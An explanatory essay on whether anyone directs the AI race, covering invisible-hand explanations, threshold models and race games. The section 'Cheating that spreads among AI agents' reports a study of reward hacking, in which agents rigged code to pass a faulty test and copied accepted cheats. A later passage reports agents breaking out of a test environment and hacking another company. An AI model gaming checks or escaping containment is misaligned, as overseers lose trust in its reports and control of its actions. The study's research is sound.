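# Does anyone direct the race to build AI? Collective outcomes that no one intends

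## What it would mean for someone to be behind the AI race

In the AI race, companies and governments compete to develop more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. A few American companies lead, Chinese developers are some months behind, and the US and Chinese governments both treat the lead as a matter of national power. People who take part in the race or study it disagree about whether anyone is in charge of it.

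The disagreement matters more now that many of the people building frontier AI say the race is too fast. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field, and wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. By September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had also supported some kind of slowdown, though they had no common plan for one, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026).

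Yet their companies keep racing. Either these people could stop and choose not to, perhaps because they do not quite mean what they say, or the speed of the race depends on something other than what any of them wants.

### Who is racing, and for what

In *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 counts six companies as leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI). In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto puts only OpenAI and Anthropic at the very front and doubts that the others will catch up. Developers further back include Cohere in Toronto and the Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs. David Bellamy, a scientist at the institute, estimates that its model is about six months behind the best.

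China has its own AI developers, including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI "czar" until May 2026 and still advises him, estimated that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The US and Chinese governments race mostly through their companies. Washington has sped up permits for data centres and supports Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure. In 2016, Beijing set a goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan adds that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits (quoted in Asia Times).

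The companies want several things at once. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists some of them: artificial general intelligence (in OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work), AI that improves itself, the best researchers, the best models, or merely the best test scores. OpenAI and Anthropic are also each trying to dominate the market before they sell shares to the public, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* puts the sums at stake in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

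The competitors have no agreed finishing line, and this affects who would accept a slower race. A company that mainly wants to keep its market share could accept a speed limit that also binds its rivals. A president who believes "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" has much less reason to accept one. Trump wrote this in a post that The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside* reproduces. The companies at the back also have little to gain from slowing down. Bellamy objects that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model on the day it began would dominate the market from then on. The heads of the leading companies say they want to slow down, but several of the companies chasing them and the American president say the opposite, so "Everyone wants to slow down" is too strong.

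### A concert where everyone stands

At a seated concert, a man in the third row stands up to see better. The people behind him can no longer see, so they stand, and so do the people behind them. Within a minute everyone is standing, less comfortable than before and with no better view.

Each person in the hall is an agent, meaning something that represents the world, has goals, and acts to achieve them. The woman in the fourth row notices that someone's back is blocking her view, wants to see the singer, and stands up. It is harder to say whether a company or a state is an agent in the same sense, though people often talk as if both are.

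An intention is the goal an agent acts for, as distinct from the act's other effects. The man in the third row stands because he intends to see the stage. He blocks other people's view but does not intend to. When the whole hall ends up standing, that is an undirected outcome, a collective result that many people's choices produce but none of them intended.

The standing audience is also an equilibrium, because no one gains by changing only their own choice. Anyone who sits down alone loses their view. Calling this an equilibrium doesn't imply that it is good or explain how everyone came to be standing. Finally, the audience has a collective action problem, because each person's sensible choice leaves the group worse off than if they all sat, which they could have done.

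People can foresee an outcome that no one directs. The man in the third row who stands up may know that the row behind him will stand too. Likewise, people can take part in the AI race while seeing its dangers clearly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), personally estimates a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. His staying at the company despite that estimate is no evidence that he or anyone else there intends that outcome.

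Some people like to stand at concerts, so it is also a mistake to assume that the whole group would prefer to sit. Those who like standing have no problem to solve. Similarly, the AI race is a collective action problem only for competitors who would be better off if they all slowed down, and people disagree about how many of them would be.

### Four answers

The people in the hall could have ended up standing in different ways. The singer may have told everyone to stand, or nobody may have told them anything. The singer may see that the people at the back are miserable and be able to get everyone to sit just by asking, but not bother. Or one might say that the crowd as a whole literally wanted to stand. Each of these possibilities has a counterpart in the AI race.

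One way to be behind the AI race is to have planned it or to steer it. Governments are the obvious candidates. A speaker in Rev's *Senate Commerce Hearing on AI Strategy* described China's approach as top-down, with the state directing capital to favoured firms. In the United States, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of the release of new frontier models without authority from Congress. But a government that urges on its own firms directs only one side of the race. Someone directing the whole race would have to steer both OpenAI and Anthropic, or both Washington and Beijing. The most prominent claims of a hidden plan in 2026 concern efforts to slow AI down. Trump wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged illegal deal to slow development.

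Another answer is that no one directs the race and that it follows from incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a game in which one option is best for each player whatever the others do, yet all lose if all take it. The Israeli newspaper Globes describes the pressure in more detail in *האזהרות מפני ה־AI מציפות את השאלה*. While a company spends longer on safety tests, a competitor may launch a better model, sign the contracts and hire the researchers. The company must also keep paying its bills, since it committed to much of its spending on computing long before any revenue came in. If this answer is right, replacing the chief executives would change the race far less than changing what each company stands to lose.

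On a third view, several powerful actors could stop the race, alone or together, but choose not to. The White House takes this view of the companies. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," Sacks said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, likewise said that a company that believes its technology is unsafe can stop without being forced. Globes argues that competitive pressure explains why slowing down is hard but does not excuse the decision to carry on. Amodei (2026) gives this view some support in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that no one could build AI safely. By calling a halt undesirable, he suggests that competitive pressure is not his only reason for continuing.

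The dispute is hard to settle from the participants' own words because each says it has no choice but thinks someone else does. The employees who signed the July statement say that their companies cannot slow down alone, and turn to the government. The government tells the companies they can stop whenever they like, but says it cannot pause alone either. Sacks makes both claims in one interview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

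The last answer is that the race itself behaves like an agent. People often talk as if it did, as when they say that the race demands a faster release. Taken literally, this is a strong claim, because the race would have to represent the world in some way and act on goals of its own, distinct from those of the companies and states in it. A process can be out of everyone's control without being an agent. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, which has no goals. His comparison fits better with the view that incentives drive the race than with the view that the race is an agent.

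These answers can be true together. Each person at the concert can sit down at any moment, but none of them can make everyone else sit. Similarly, it may be that incentives keep each AI company in the race as long as it decides alone, but that three or four chief executives and two heads of state could stop the race by deciding together.

How anyone who dislikes the race should respond depends on who or what is behind it. If there is a director, the response should be to find and expose that person. If incentives drive the race, exposure is useless because the next person in the same job would do the same, and the response should be rules, inspections and agreements that reduce the disadvantage of slowing down. If a few people could stop but will not, persuading them may be a more direct way to achieve what a treaty would. Altman seems to have had this in mind when, as Alberto tells it, he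 answered Trump's refusal by pointing out that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize. If the race itself were an agent, reformers would have to expect it to work around whatever they put in its way.

### Who started it, who keeps it going, who could end it

"Who is behind the race?" can mean who started it, who keeps it going, or who could end it. These can be different people, as they are at a concert where everyone stands because the people in front of them are standing. The man in the third row who stood first started it, though he may only have been taking off his coat. Everyone now standing keeps it going, including people who came in late, and it would continue if he went home. The singer, who was never part of it, could end it.

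凤凰网 dates the race among technology companies from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022. Even if that is correct, it shows only who moved first. OpenAI could not end the race today by leaving it, because its rivals would still be competing with each other.

People who joined the race to make it safer may also help keep it going. Amodei founded Anthropic partly to set an example of careful practice that other companies would have to match. He grants that the example works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race by racing itself, which is a bad trade-off if its safety standards are too low anyway. This criticism does not assume that Anthropic started the race or could end it.

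Alberto pictures the power to end the race as two keys, one held by Trump and the other by Xi Jinping. The American government has shown that it can delay a product. In 2026 it suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full release of another model, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But stopping a company from training its next model would go much further than keeping a model from customers, and neither measure would bind a developer in China.

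Much of the disagreement between Sacks and the signers of the July statement is about what they mean by "could". Sacks means that nothing prevents a company from stopping its own work. He is right, since OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The signers mean that no company can slow the field by slowing itself, and OpenAI's pause is consistent with that too, because the race continued. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sorts its proposals by who would have to act. Anthropic can let outside evaluators work inside the company without anyone else's agreement. Limits on the rate of progress require cooperation from the other companies in democratic countries, and in some forms help from their governments, because the law may forbid competitors to agree on such limits. A worldwide arrangement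 also requires China's cooperation.

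## How separate choices add up to an outcome nobody chose

If no one directs the AI race, a full explanation of it would show, step by step, how people pursuing their own ends produce a result that none of them is aiming at. Citing "incentives" leaves out those steps. Philosophers and social scientists have worked on explanations of this kind since the eighteenth century, mostly for things like prices, neighbourhoods and riots.

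The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), observed that people trying only to remove an inconvenience or gain a nearby advantage arrive at ends they had not imagined. He thought that nations stumble on their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design", and he distrusted histories that credited a nation's constitution to one wise founder.

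Adam Smith gave this idea its best-known image nine years later, in *The Wealth of Nations*. A merchant invests his money at home because he can keep an eye on it there. This raises the whole country's output, and Smith wrote that an "invisible hand" leads the merchant to promote an end he did not intend. People can also do harm without intending to.

The economist Friedrich Hayek used Ferguson's phrase as the title of an essay, and Liberty Fund's *Portrait of Adam Ferguson* traces Hayek's notion of "spontaneous order" to it. One of Hayek's examples is a footpath across rough country. The first walker takes whatever way looks easiest and tramples it a little. That makes it slightly easier for the next walker, who takes it too. After enough people have walked the same way, there is a path that nobody planned.

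The American sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, lists five reasons why results so often differ from what people meant to achieve. People may not know enough to predict the results. They may make a mistake, often by assuming that what worked last time will work again. They may want the immediate result so much that they ignore other effects. Their values may oblige them to act regardless of the consequences. And a public prediction may change the behaviour it describes. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that workers would grow ever more miserable, which encouraged workers to form unions and so helped to prevent that outcome.

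Merton's list only partly explains the AI race, because it addresses results that people fail to foresee. Some of the people building AI describe the dangers of the race in detail and continue anyway, so a full explanation also has to account for participants who know where the race may lead.

### Invisible hands and hidden hands

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, restated a distinction he had drawn twenty years earlier. An invisible-hand explanation shows how something that looks designed could arise from the actions of people who didn't intend it. A hidden-hand explanation attributes seemingly accidental or unconnected events to someone's plan. Trump offers a hidden-hand explanation when he blames a "sick conspiracy" for opposition to AI, as do the consumers who accuse four AI companies of an illegal deal to slow down.

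Nozick described two processes through which an invisible hand can operate. One is a filter that removes whatever does not fit a pattern, as when only firms that cover their costs stay in business. The other is mutual adjustment, in which each person responds to the people nearby, which changes those people's surroundings, and they respond in turn until a stable pattern forms.

Invisible and hidden hands can both operate in the same society. Nozick imagines a society with no ruling class, where rich parents who want their children to do well send them to schools where they meet other rich children. The children later marry each other, hire from the same circles, sit on each other's boards and set up organisations to discuss public affairs with officials. Eventually, a small group may be steering the society, although nobody set out to create one.

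A government can also write rules so that people following their own interests will produce the pattern it wants. Nozick points out that people inside such an institution cannot see the pattern, but its designers can. So even if every AI company is only responding to incentives, someone may have set those incentives to produce the race.

Anyone can make up a story in which separate choices add up to a larger pattern, so we need a standard for telling good stories from bad. *Invisible-hand explanations*, by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1978), proposes one, which *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered* (Curren, 1987) sets out and criticises. On her account, the story must begin before the pattern exists, with individuals who have ordinary beliefs and goals and act sensibly on them, neither foreseeing nor intending the pattern. A mechanism must then combine their actions into the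 pattern, stage by stage. The story should also sound like the normal course of events, so one that depends on a freak coincidence would fail.

Curren thinks Ullmann-Margalit's ban on foresight is too strict. Traders in a competitive market may foresee that the price of beets will rise, and one of them may even try to push it up. If none is big enough to move the price, their foresight and effort make no difference. Curren argues that the explanation requires only that no person or group has the power, the foresight and the effort together. This version suits the AI race much better because it allows the participants to foresee the outcome.

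Curren also objects that a list of stages is not yet a mechanism. A good explanation includes what moves people from each stage to the next, which is usually what they want and believe. An account of how a pattern arose may also not explain why it lasts. Explaining that requires showing how the parts of the pattern sustain each other.

### A street that sorts itself

In 1969, the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of segregation simple enough to run with coins on a table. In the version Curren describes, 35 white and 35 black people live in a row of seventy houses, in random order. Each person cares about nine houses, their own and the four on each side. They are happy to live among people of the other colour as long as their own colour is not in the minority in those nine houses.

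A white resident has three white neighbours and five black ones. Counting herself, only four of the nine residents are white, so she moves to the nearest place where white people are not outnumbered. Her departure may leave a white neighbour outnumbered, who may then want to move too, and her arrival may put a black resident in the minority. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and the street has separated into six clusters by colour.

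A mixed street would have suited the residents just as well. If black and white residents alternated, someone in the middle of the row would have four neighbours of each colour and, counting themselves, would belong to a majority of five to four. No one would have a reason to move. The mixed and segregated streets are both equilibria, and which one emerges depends on how the residents are arranged at the start. Someone who saw only the segregated street would probably guess that its residents disliked each other far more than they do.

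The model is limited by its assumption that people have a sharp cut-off, content at five out of nine and moving out at four. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, report that when Bruch and Mare let people respond more gradually, the segregated pattern became unstable.

Even when a mechanism could produce a pattern, something else may have produced it. In American cities, officials and lenders also separated people on purpose. The Federal Housing Administration long refused to insure mortgages in many black neighbourhoods. A map of a segregated city may look much the same whether residents sorted themselves or officials sorted them, so the map alone cannot show whether anyone directed the segregation.

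### A hundred people in a square

Sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) adapted Schelling's idea to any choice between two options that depends on how many other people choose each, such as whether to join a strike or a riot. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Rioting becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police can arrest only so many people. An angry person with little to lose may riot alone, while a cautious shopkeeper may wait for eighty others to join first.

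Granovetter imagines 100 people milling around in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be rioting before they join in. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so it continues until all 100 are rioting.

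If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first rioter still breaks the window. But everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one.

Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people are rioting now, F(n) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first crowd, F(0) is 1, F(1) is 2, and so on up to F(99), which is 100, so the riot grows to 100 people. In the second crowd, F(0) is 1 but F(1) is also 1, so the riot stops at one person.

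The average threshold is 49.50 in one crowd and 49.51 in the other. Yet Granovetter supposes that a newspaper would describe the first as "a crowd of radicals" and the second as solid citizens watching a "demented troublemaker". He concludes that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what they do together. The same warning applies to concluding from the speed of the AI race that the people in it must be reckless.

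Real thresholds do not come in a neat row from 0 to 99, but Granovetter found a similar effect with thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his formula, about four people out of 100 riot if the standard deviation (a measure of how much the thresholds vary) is 12, and practically everyone riots if it is 13. No observer would notice such a small difference in variation.

So an outcome that nobody directs can still depend on one person. The person with threshold 1 joins the one person already rioting, and 98 others follow. He does not plan, lead or start the riot, and he probably has no idea that his choice matters. He has no special power either, since his choice matters only because of where everyone else's thresholds happen to be. The same arithmetic can work against those who want to leave a race. If one chief executive would slow down unprompted, but all the others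 are waiting for at least two to do so first, only that one will slow down.

How well this applies to real groups depends on their size. Macy and Evtushenko point out that the people in Granovetter's model are implausibly exact, because they act the moment the crowd reaches their threshold and never before. They simulated crowds of 100 near the tipping point and let each person sometimes act out of character. Without this randomness, about a quarter of the riots reached nearly everyone and the others failed. With it, someone eventually acted before the crowd reached their threshold, and within 25 steps the riots had spread to the whole crowd. But in groups of ten, the outcome stayed almost as unpredictable as before, because there were fewer people to act out of character and larger gaps between their thresholds. With about six companies in the lead, the AI race is closer to the group of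 ten, so what one person does may matter a good deal.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Granovetter did not test his model on real crowds, and nobody can run the same riot twice with one person changed. Researchers can come close to this with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to find out how cheating spreads.

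Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them, and required agents to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated anyway, for instance by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

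Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, but not whether the tests had accepted it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Where the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

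That last comparison may overstate how much one agent influences the next because the cheating neighbours, apart from the planted cheater, were not chosen at random. Vaid got better evidence of cause and effect by showing agents the identical cheat and changing only its label. Agents were much more likely to copy the cheat if it was labelled "accepted". But in one experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

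As in Granovetter's square, the result depended on who was in the crowd. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, never cheated. In all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A chain of copying would presumably stop when it reached such an agent.

Vaid traced much of the early cheating in teams to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents who worked alone and read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who did not read it and had an empty record. The sentence was true and did not recommend cheating. Someone who writes a rule like this in a real company could cause widespread cheating without intending to.

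The agents may have copied for a different reason from Granovetter's rioters, who join because a larger crowd makes joining safer. A teammate's cheat also supplied working code for a test that no correct program could pass, so some agents may simply have learned from it how to cheat. The effect was limited, since all 3,055 submissions followed the rule when the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the experiments provide little evidence about how other kinds of bad behaviour spread.

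### Real plots

All these examples might suggest that looking for a director is naive. The philosopher Karl Popper made the classic case for this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that we explain a war or a depression by finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. Popper saw this theory as a leftover from religion, with powerful men in place of Homer's gods. He accepted that people conspire. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* summarizes his view as being that few conspiracies succeed, because few things turn out exactly as intended, and that the proper task of social science is to explain what nobody foresaw.

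In *Popper Revisited Or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, Charles Pigden (1995) agrees that the theory is false, but says that no sane person holds it. A particular event could still be a plot even though some events have other causes. Pigden defines a conspiracy as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action, and there have been many of these in history. In 1688 English nobles secretly invited William of Orange to invade, William hid the purpose of the army he was raising, and King James's leading officers had arranged to desert him. The plot succeeded and changed how Britain was governed.

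Pigden's grimmest example is the Ukrainian famine of 1932–3, which killed millions. Drawing on the historian Robert Conquest, Pigden argues that Stalin caused it deliberately, by requisitioning the peasants' grain to break their resistance. Most people would assume that bad weather and bad policy cause a famine, but in this case presuming that nobody intended the outcome led people to the wrong answer.

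Even failed plots can matter. The Soviet officials who tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991 wanted to save the Soviet state but hastened its end. Popper would rightly count this as an unintended consequence, but nobody could explain it without mentioning the plot. Some people cite a 2016 study by Grimes as evidence that conspiracies usually fail, but *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* argues that the study is seriously flawed.

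Popper's advice is still sound as a method. Someone who begins by asking who wanted an outcome will overlook that footpaths and segregated streets can form without anyone wanting them. But "no one planned the AI race" is also a factual claim, and it needs evidence as much as the claim that someone plotted it.

### Tests for direction

Four questions help to establish whether anyone is directing an outcome, though none of them settles the matter alone.

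To direct an outcome, a person must intend it, have the power to bring it about, and use that power. People can foresee a result without intending it, as when a man stands up at a concert knowing that the row behind him will stand too. They intend the result if they would think their plan had failed without it. A person can also want a result without directing it, as when a glazier is pleased that a riot he had no part in has broken every window in the square.

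If the result would still happen after replacing any one actor with someone else who might plausibly have held the same position, no single person is directing it, though a group still might be. If replacing one person would change the result, that person matters, but may be no more of a director than the man with threshold 1.

One sign that someone is directing an outcome is that they step in because the overall result is drifting, and try something else if the first attempt fails. A central bank does this when it raises interest rates to bring inflation back down to its target. A return to normal is not enough to show direction, because it can also happen without anyone managing the overall result. The price of beets tends to come back down after a bad harvest, but only because farmers see a high price and plant more.

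Records can help show whether someone planned an outcome, as in Pigden's example from 1727. When George II came to the British throne that year, he did not announce who his chief minister would be, and rival politicians competed for his favour by voting him a much larger allowance. The king may have been undecided and lucky, or someone close to him may have seen the advantage of keeping everyone guessing. The outcome is the same either way, but the Duke of Newcastle's papers show Robert Walpole, the minister who was supposedly in disgrace, discussing a larger allowance with the king one day after news of the old king's death reached England. Pigden concludes that there probably was a plot. A lack of such papers would have been much weaker evidence against one, since plotters try not to leave any. Some recorded plans are also never carried out, as when Nixon's attorney general vetoed a scheme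 to compromise Democratic delegates aboard yachts.

The answers may also depend on whom one asks. In Vaid's networks, no agent needed to care whether the other 255 cheated. But Vaid had planted a cheater in each network and had written down predictions before the experiment began. An investigator who questioned only the agents would not have learned this.

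## When racing pays each competitor but harms them all

Granovetter's model takes each rioter's threshold as given, so it does not explain why one person joins in once two others are rioting while another waits for eighty. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains choices by their payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good or bad a possible result would be for a player, and game theorists work out what a player who wants the highest payoff would do. People who call the AI race a trap often name one game while describing another, which matters because some of these games are much easier to escape than others.

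### Prisoners, hunters, drivers and herdsmen

Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each the same deal. If both keep quiet, each will serve one year. If only one testifies, he goes free and the other serves ten. If both testify, each serves five. Each suspect does better by testifying, whatever his partner does. If his partner keeps quiet, he serves nothing instead of one year, and if his partner testifies, he serves five years instead of ten. So both testify, and each serves five years when he could have served one. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only Nash equilibrium is for both to testify. Promising each other beforehand to keep quiet would not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

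In a stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so a hunter will stay if he trusts his partner to stay, and go after a hare if he doubts him. The game has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both chase hares. Unlike the prisoners, the hunters have no reason to break an agreement if each expects the other to keep it.

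In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both may die. Each wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so trust makes matters worse, because a driver who is sure that the other will swerve has good reason to keep going. A driver can win by convincing the other that he himself cannot turn.

The best-known version with many players is a shared pasture. In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) imagined a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal to his herd. He keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of nearly 1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, a loss of about 1. If there are ten of them, he gains about 1 and loses about a tenth, so he adds the animal. The others do the same, and they all keep adding animals until the pasture is bare. Hardin's herdsmen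 never talk to each other or make rules, but Elinor Ostrom later found that real communities often do both.

The pasture is an imperfect comparison for the worst fears about AI. Hardin's herdsman ignores nine tenths of the damage he does because it falls on other people. But an AI disaster that killed everyone would kill the heads of AI companies too. Even if they ignored what other people stand to lose, the risk to their own lives could be enough to stop them. Lesser harms, such as fraud or hacking that mostly hurts strangers, are much closer to Hardin's overgrazing.

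### What a small group can do

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a shared interest will not necessarily act on it together, contrary to a common assumption. A worker enjoys the higher wages a union wins whether or not he pays dues, and his own dues make no noticeable difference to the result. In a large group, therefore, self-interested people will not contribute unless someone compels them or gives contributors a separate reward. Olson stressed that this is true even when everyone agrees on the goal and how to reach it.

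Small groups are different. According to the study-notes archive Wikisum, Olson classifies groups by how much one member matters. In a "latent" group, no one notices if a single member contributes nothing, while in an "intermediate" group, others do notice. In a "privileged" group, some member gains so much from the shared good that providing it alone is worthwhile for them.

Suppose one company owns half the ships that use a harbour. A lighthouse would cost 30 and be worth 100 to the shipowners in total. The company's share of the benefit is 50, so it builds the lighthouse, and the small shipowners use it for free. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Now suppose a second lighthouse would cost 60 and also be worth 100. The company would still gain only 50 from it, so nobody builds it, even though the shipowners as a whole would benefit. Small groups often provide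 some of a shared good, but Olson expected them to provide less than would be best for the group.

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, identifies two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The competitors in neither race form a latent group, because everyone would notice if OpenAI or China stopped. Olson's argument therefore suggests that they will cooperate to some extent, but less than would serve their common interest.

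It is also harder for one company to slow AI development alone than for one shipowner to provide a lighthouse, which shines whatever the smaller shipowners do. If one AI company stops, the others keep going and reach the same point a little later, so a company six months ahead can delay progress by about six months. A company with a lead of several years could delay it much longer without being overtaken. But if only OpenAI and Anthropic are at the front, as Alberto believes, neither has such a lead. An agreement between those two to slow down would soon depend on the companies just behind them slowing down too.

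### One race, three games

A small example shows how much depends on the danger. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of anything.

Two labs compete for a prize worth 100. If both race, or both slow down, each has an even chance of winning, so its expected prize is 50. If only one races, it wins. The loser gets 0, but a disaster destroys the prize and gives both labs −100. A lab's expected payoff is its expected prize times the chance of avoiding disaster, minus 100 times the chance of disaster. If both labs slow down, the risk of disaster is 5%, and each lab's expected payoff is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5.

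Suppose the risk is 20% if one lab races and 30% if both do. A lab that races alone gets 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Its slower rival has no chance of the prize but shares the danger, so it gets −0.2 × 100 = −20. If both race, each gets 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. A lab does better by racing whether its rival slows down (60 against 42.5) or races (5 against −20). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs race and get 5 each, although each would have got 42.5 if both had slowed down.

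Now let the risk be 60% if one races and 70% if both do. The lone racer gets 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and its slower rival gets −60. If both race, each gets 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 100 = −55. These payoffs change the game from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. A lab should now slow down if it expects its rival to slow down, because 42.5 is better than −20, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because −55 is slightly better than −60.

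Finally, suppose the risk is 90% if one lab races and 95% if both do. A lab that races alone gets 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, and its rival gets −90. If both race, each gets 0.05 × 50 − 0.95 × 100 = −92.5. Slowing down is now better whatever the rival does, so a lab that races is making a mistake.

| Risk if one races / both race | Both slow down | Racing alone | Slowing down alone | Both race | Game |
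|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 42.5 | 60 | −20 | 5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% / 70% | 42.5 | −20 | −60 | −55 | Stag hunt |
| 90% / 95% | 42.5 | −80 | −90 | −92.5 | Racing never pays |

Only the risk differs between these games. If a second racer always adds ten percentage points to the risk, the game is a prisoner's dilemma until the risk from a lone racer reaches about 29%, then a stag hunt until it reaches 70%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar order in a race that unfolds over time. Racing is the only outcome at low risk, either racing or restraint is possible at intermediate risk, and restraint is the only outcome at high risk.

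The example can also become a game of chicken. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer but 50% with two, perhaps because two labs at full speed skip tests that a lab with a clear lead would run. A lab still gets 60 by racing alone and −20 by slowing down alone, but −25 if both race. Each lab then wants to race only if the other doesn't. In such a game, a lab benefits from convincing its rival that it cannot stop, which is a reason to be cautious when anyone in the AI race makes that claim.

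A worse disaster changes the game in much the same way as a more likely one. If the risks are again 20% and 30%, but each lab loses 300 in a disaster instead of 100, racing alone is worth 20 and slowing down together is worth 32.5, so the game is a stag hunt. If each lab loses 900, slowing down is best whatever the rival does. So two people who agree on the chance of disaster may still disagree about which game the labs are in, because they disagree about how bad the disaster would be.

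### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Axios calls the AI race "the classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer if they all slowed down, but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well, because in both games the worst position is to be the only one holding back. But if a company were certain that its rivals had slowed down, it would race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma and slow down too in a stag hunt. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that no company can slow down alone, which is also consistent with both games.

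In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that each competitor does better by racing, whatever the others do. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff from not cooperating, a worse result for everyone when no one cooperates, and no easy way to enforce an agreement. He finds all five in AI development. As evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, he points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But an army runs little risk of destroying itself by launching more drones. The drone war is good evidence about arms races in which only the enemy's weapons are dangerous, but people disagree about whether AI is such a race, because a developer's own systems might endanger it too.

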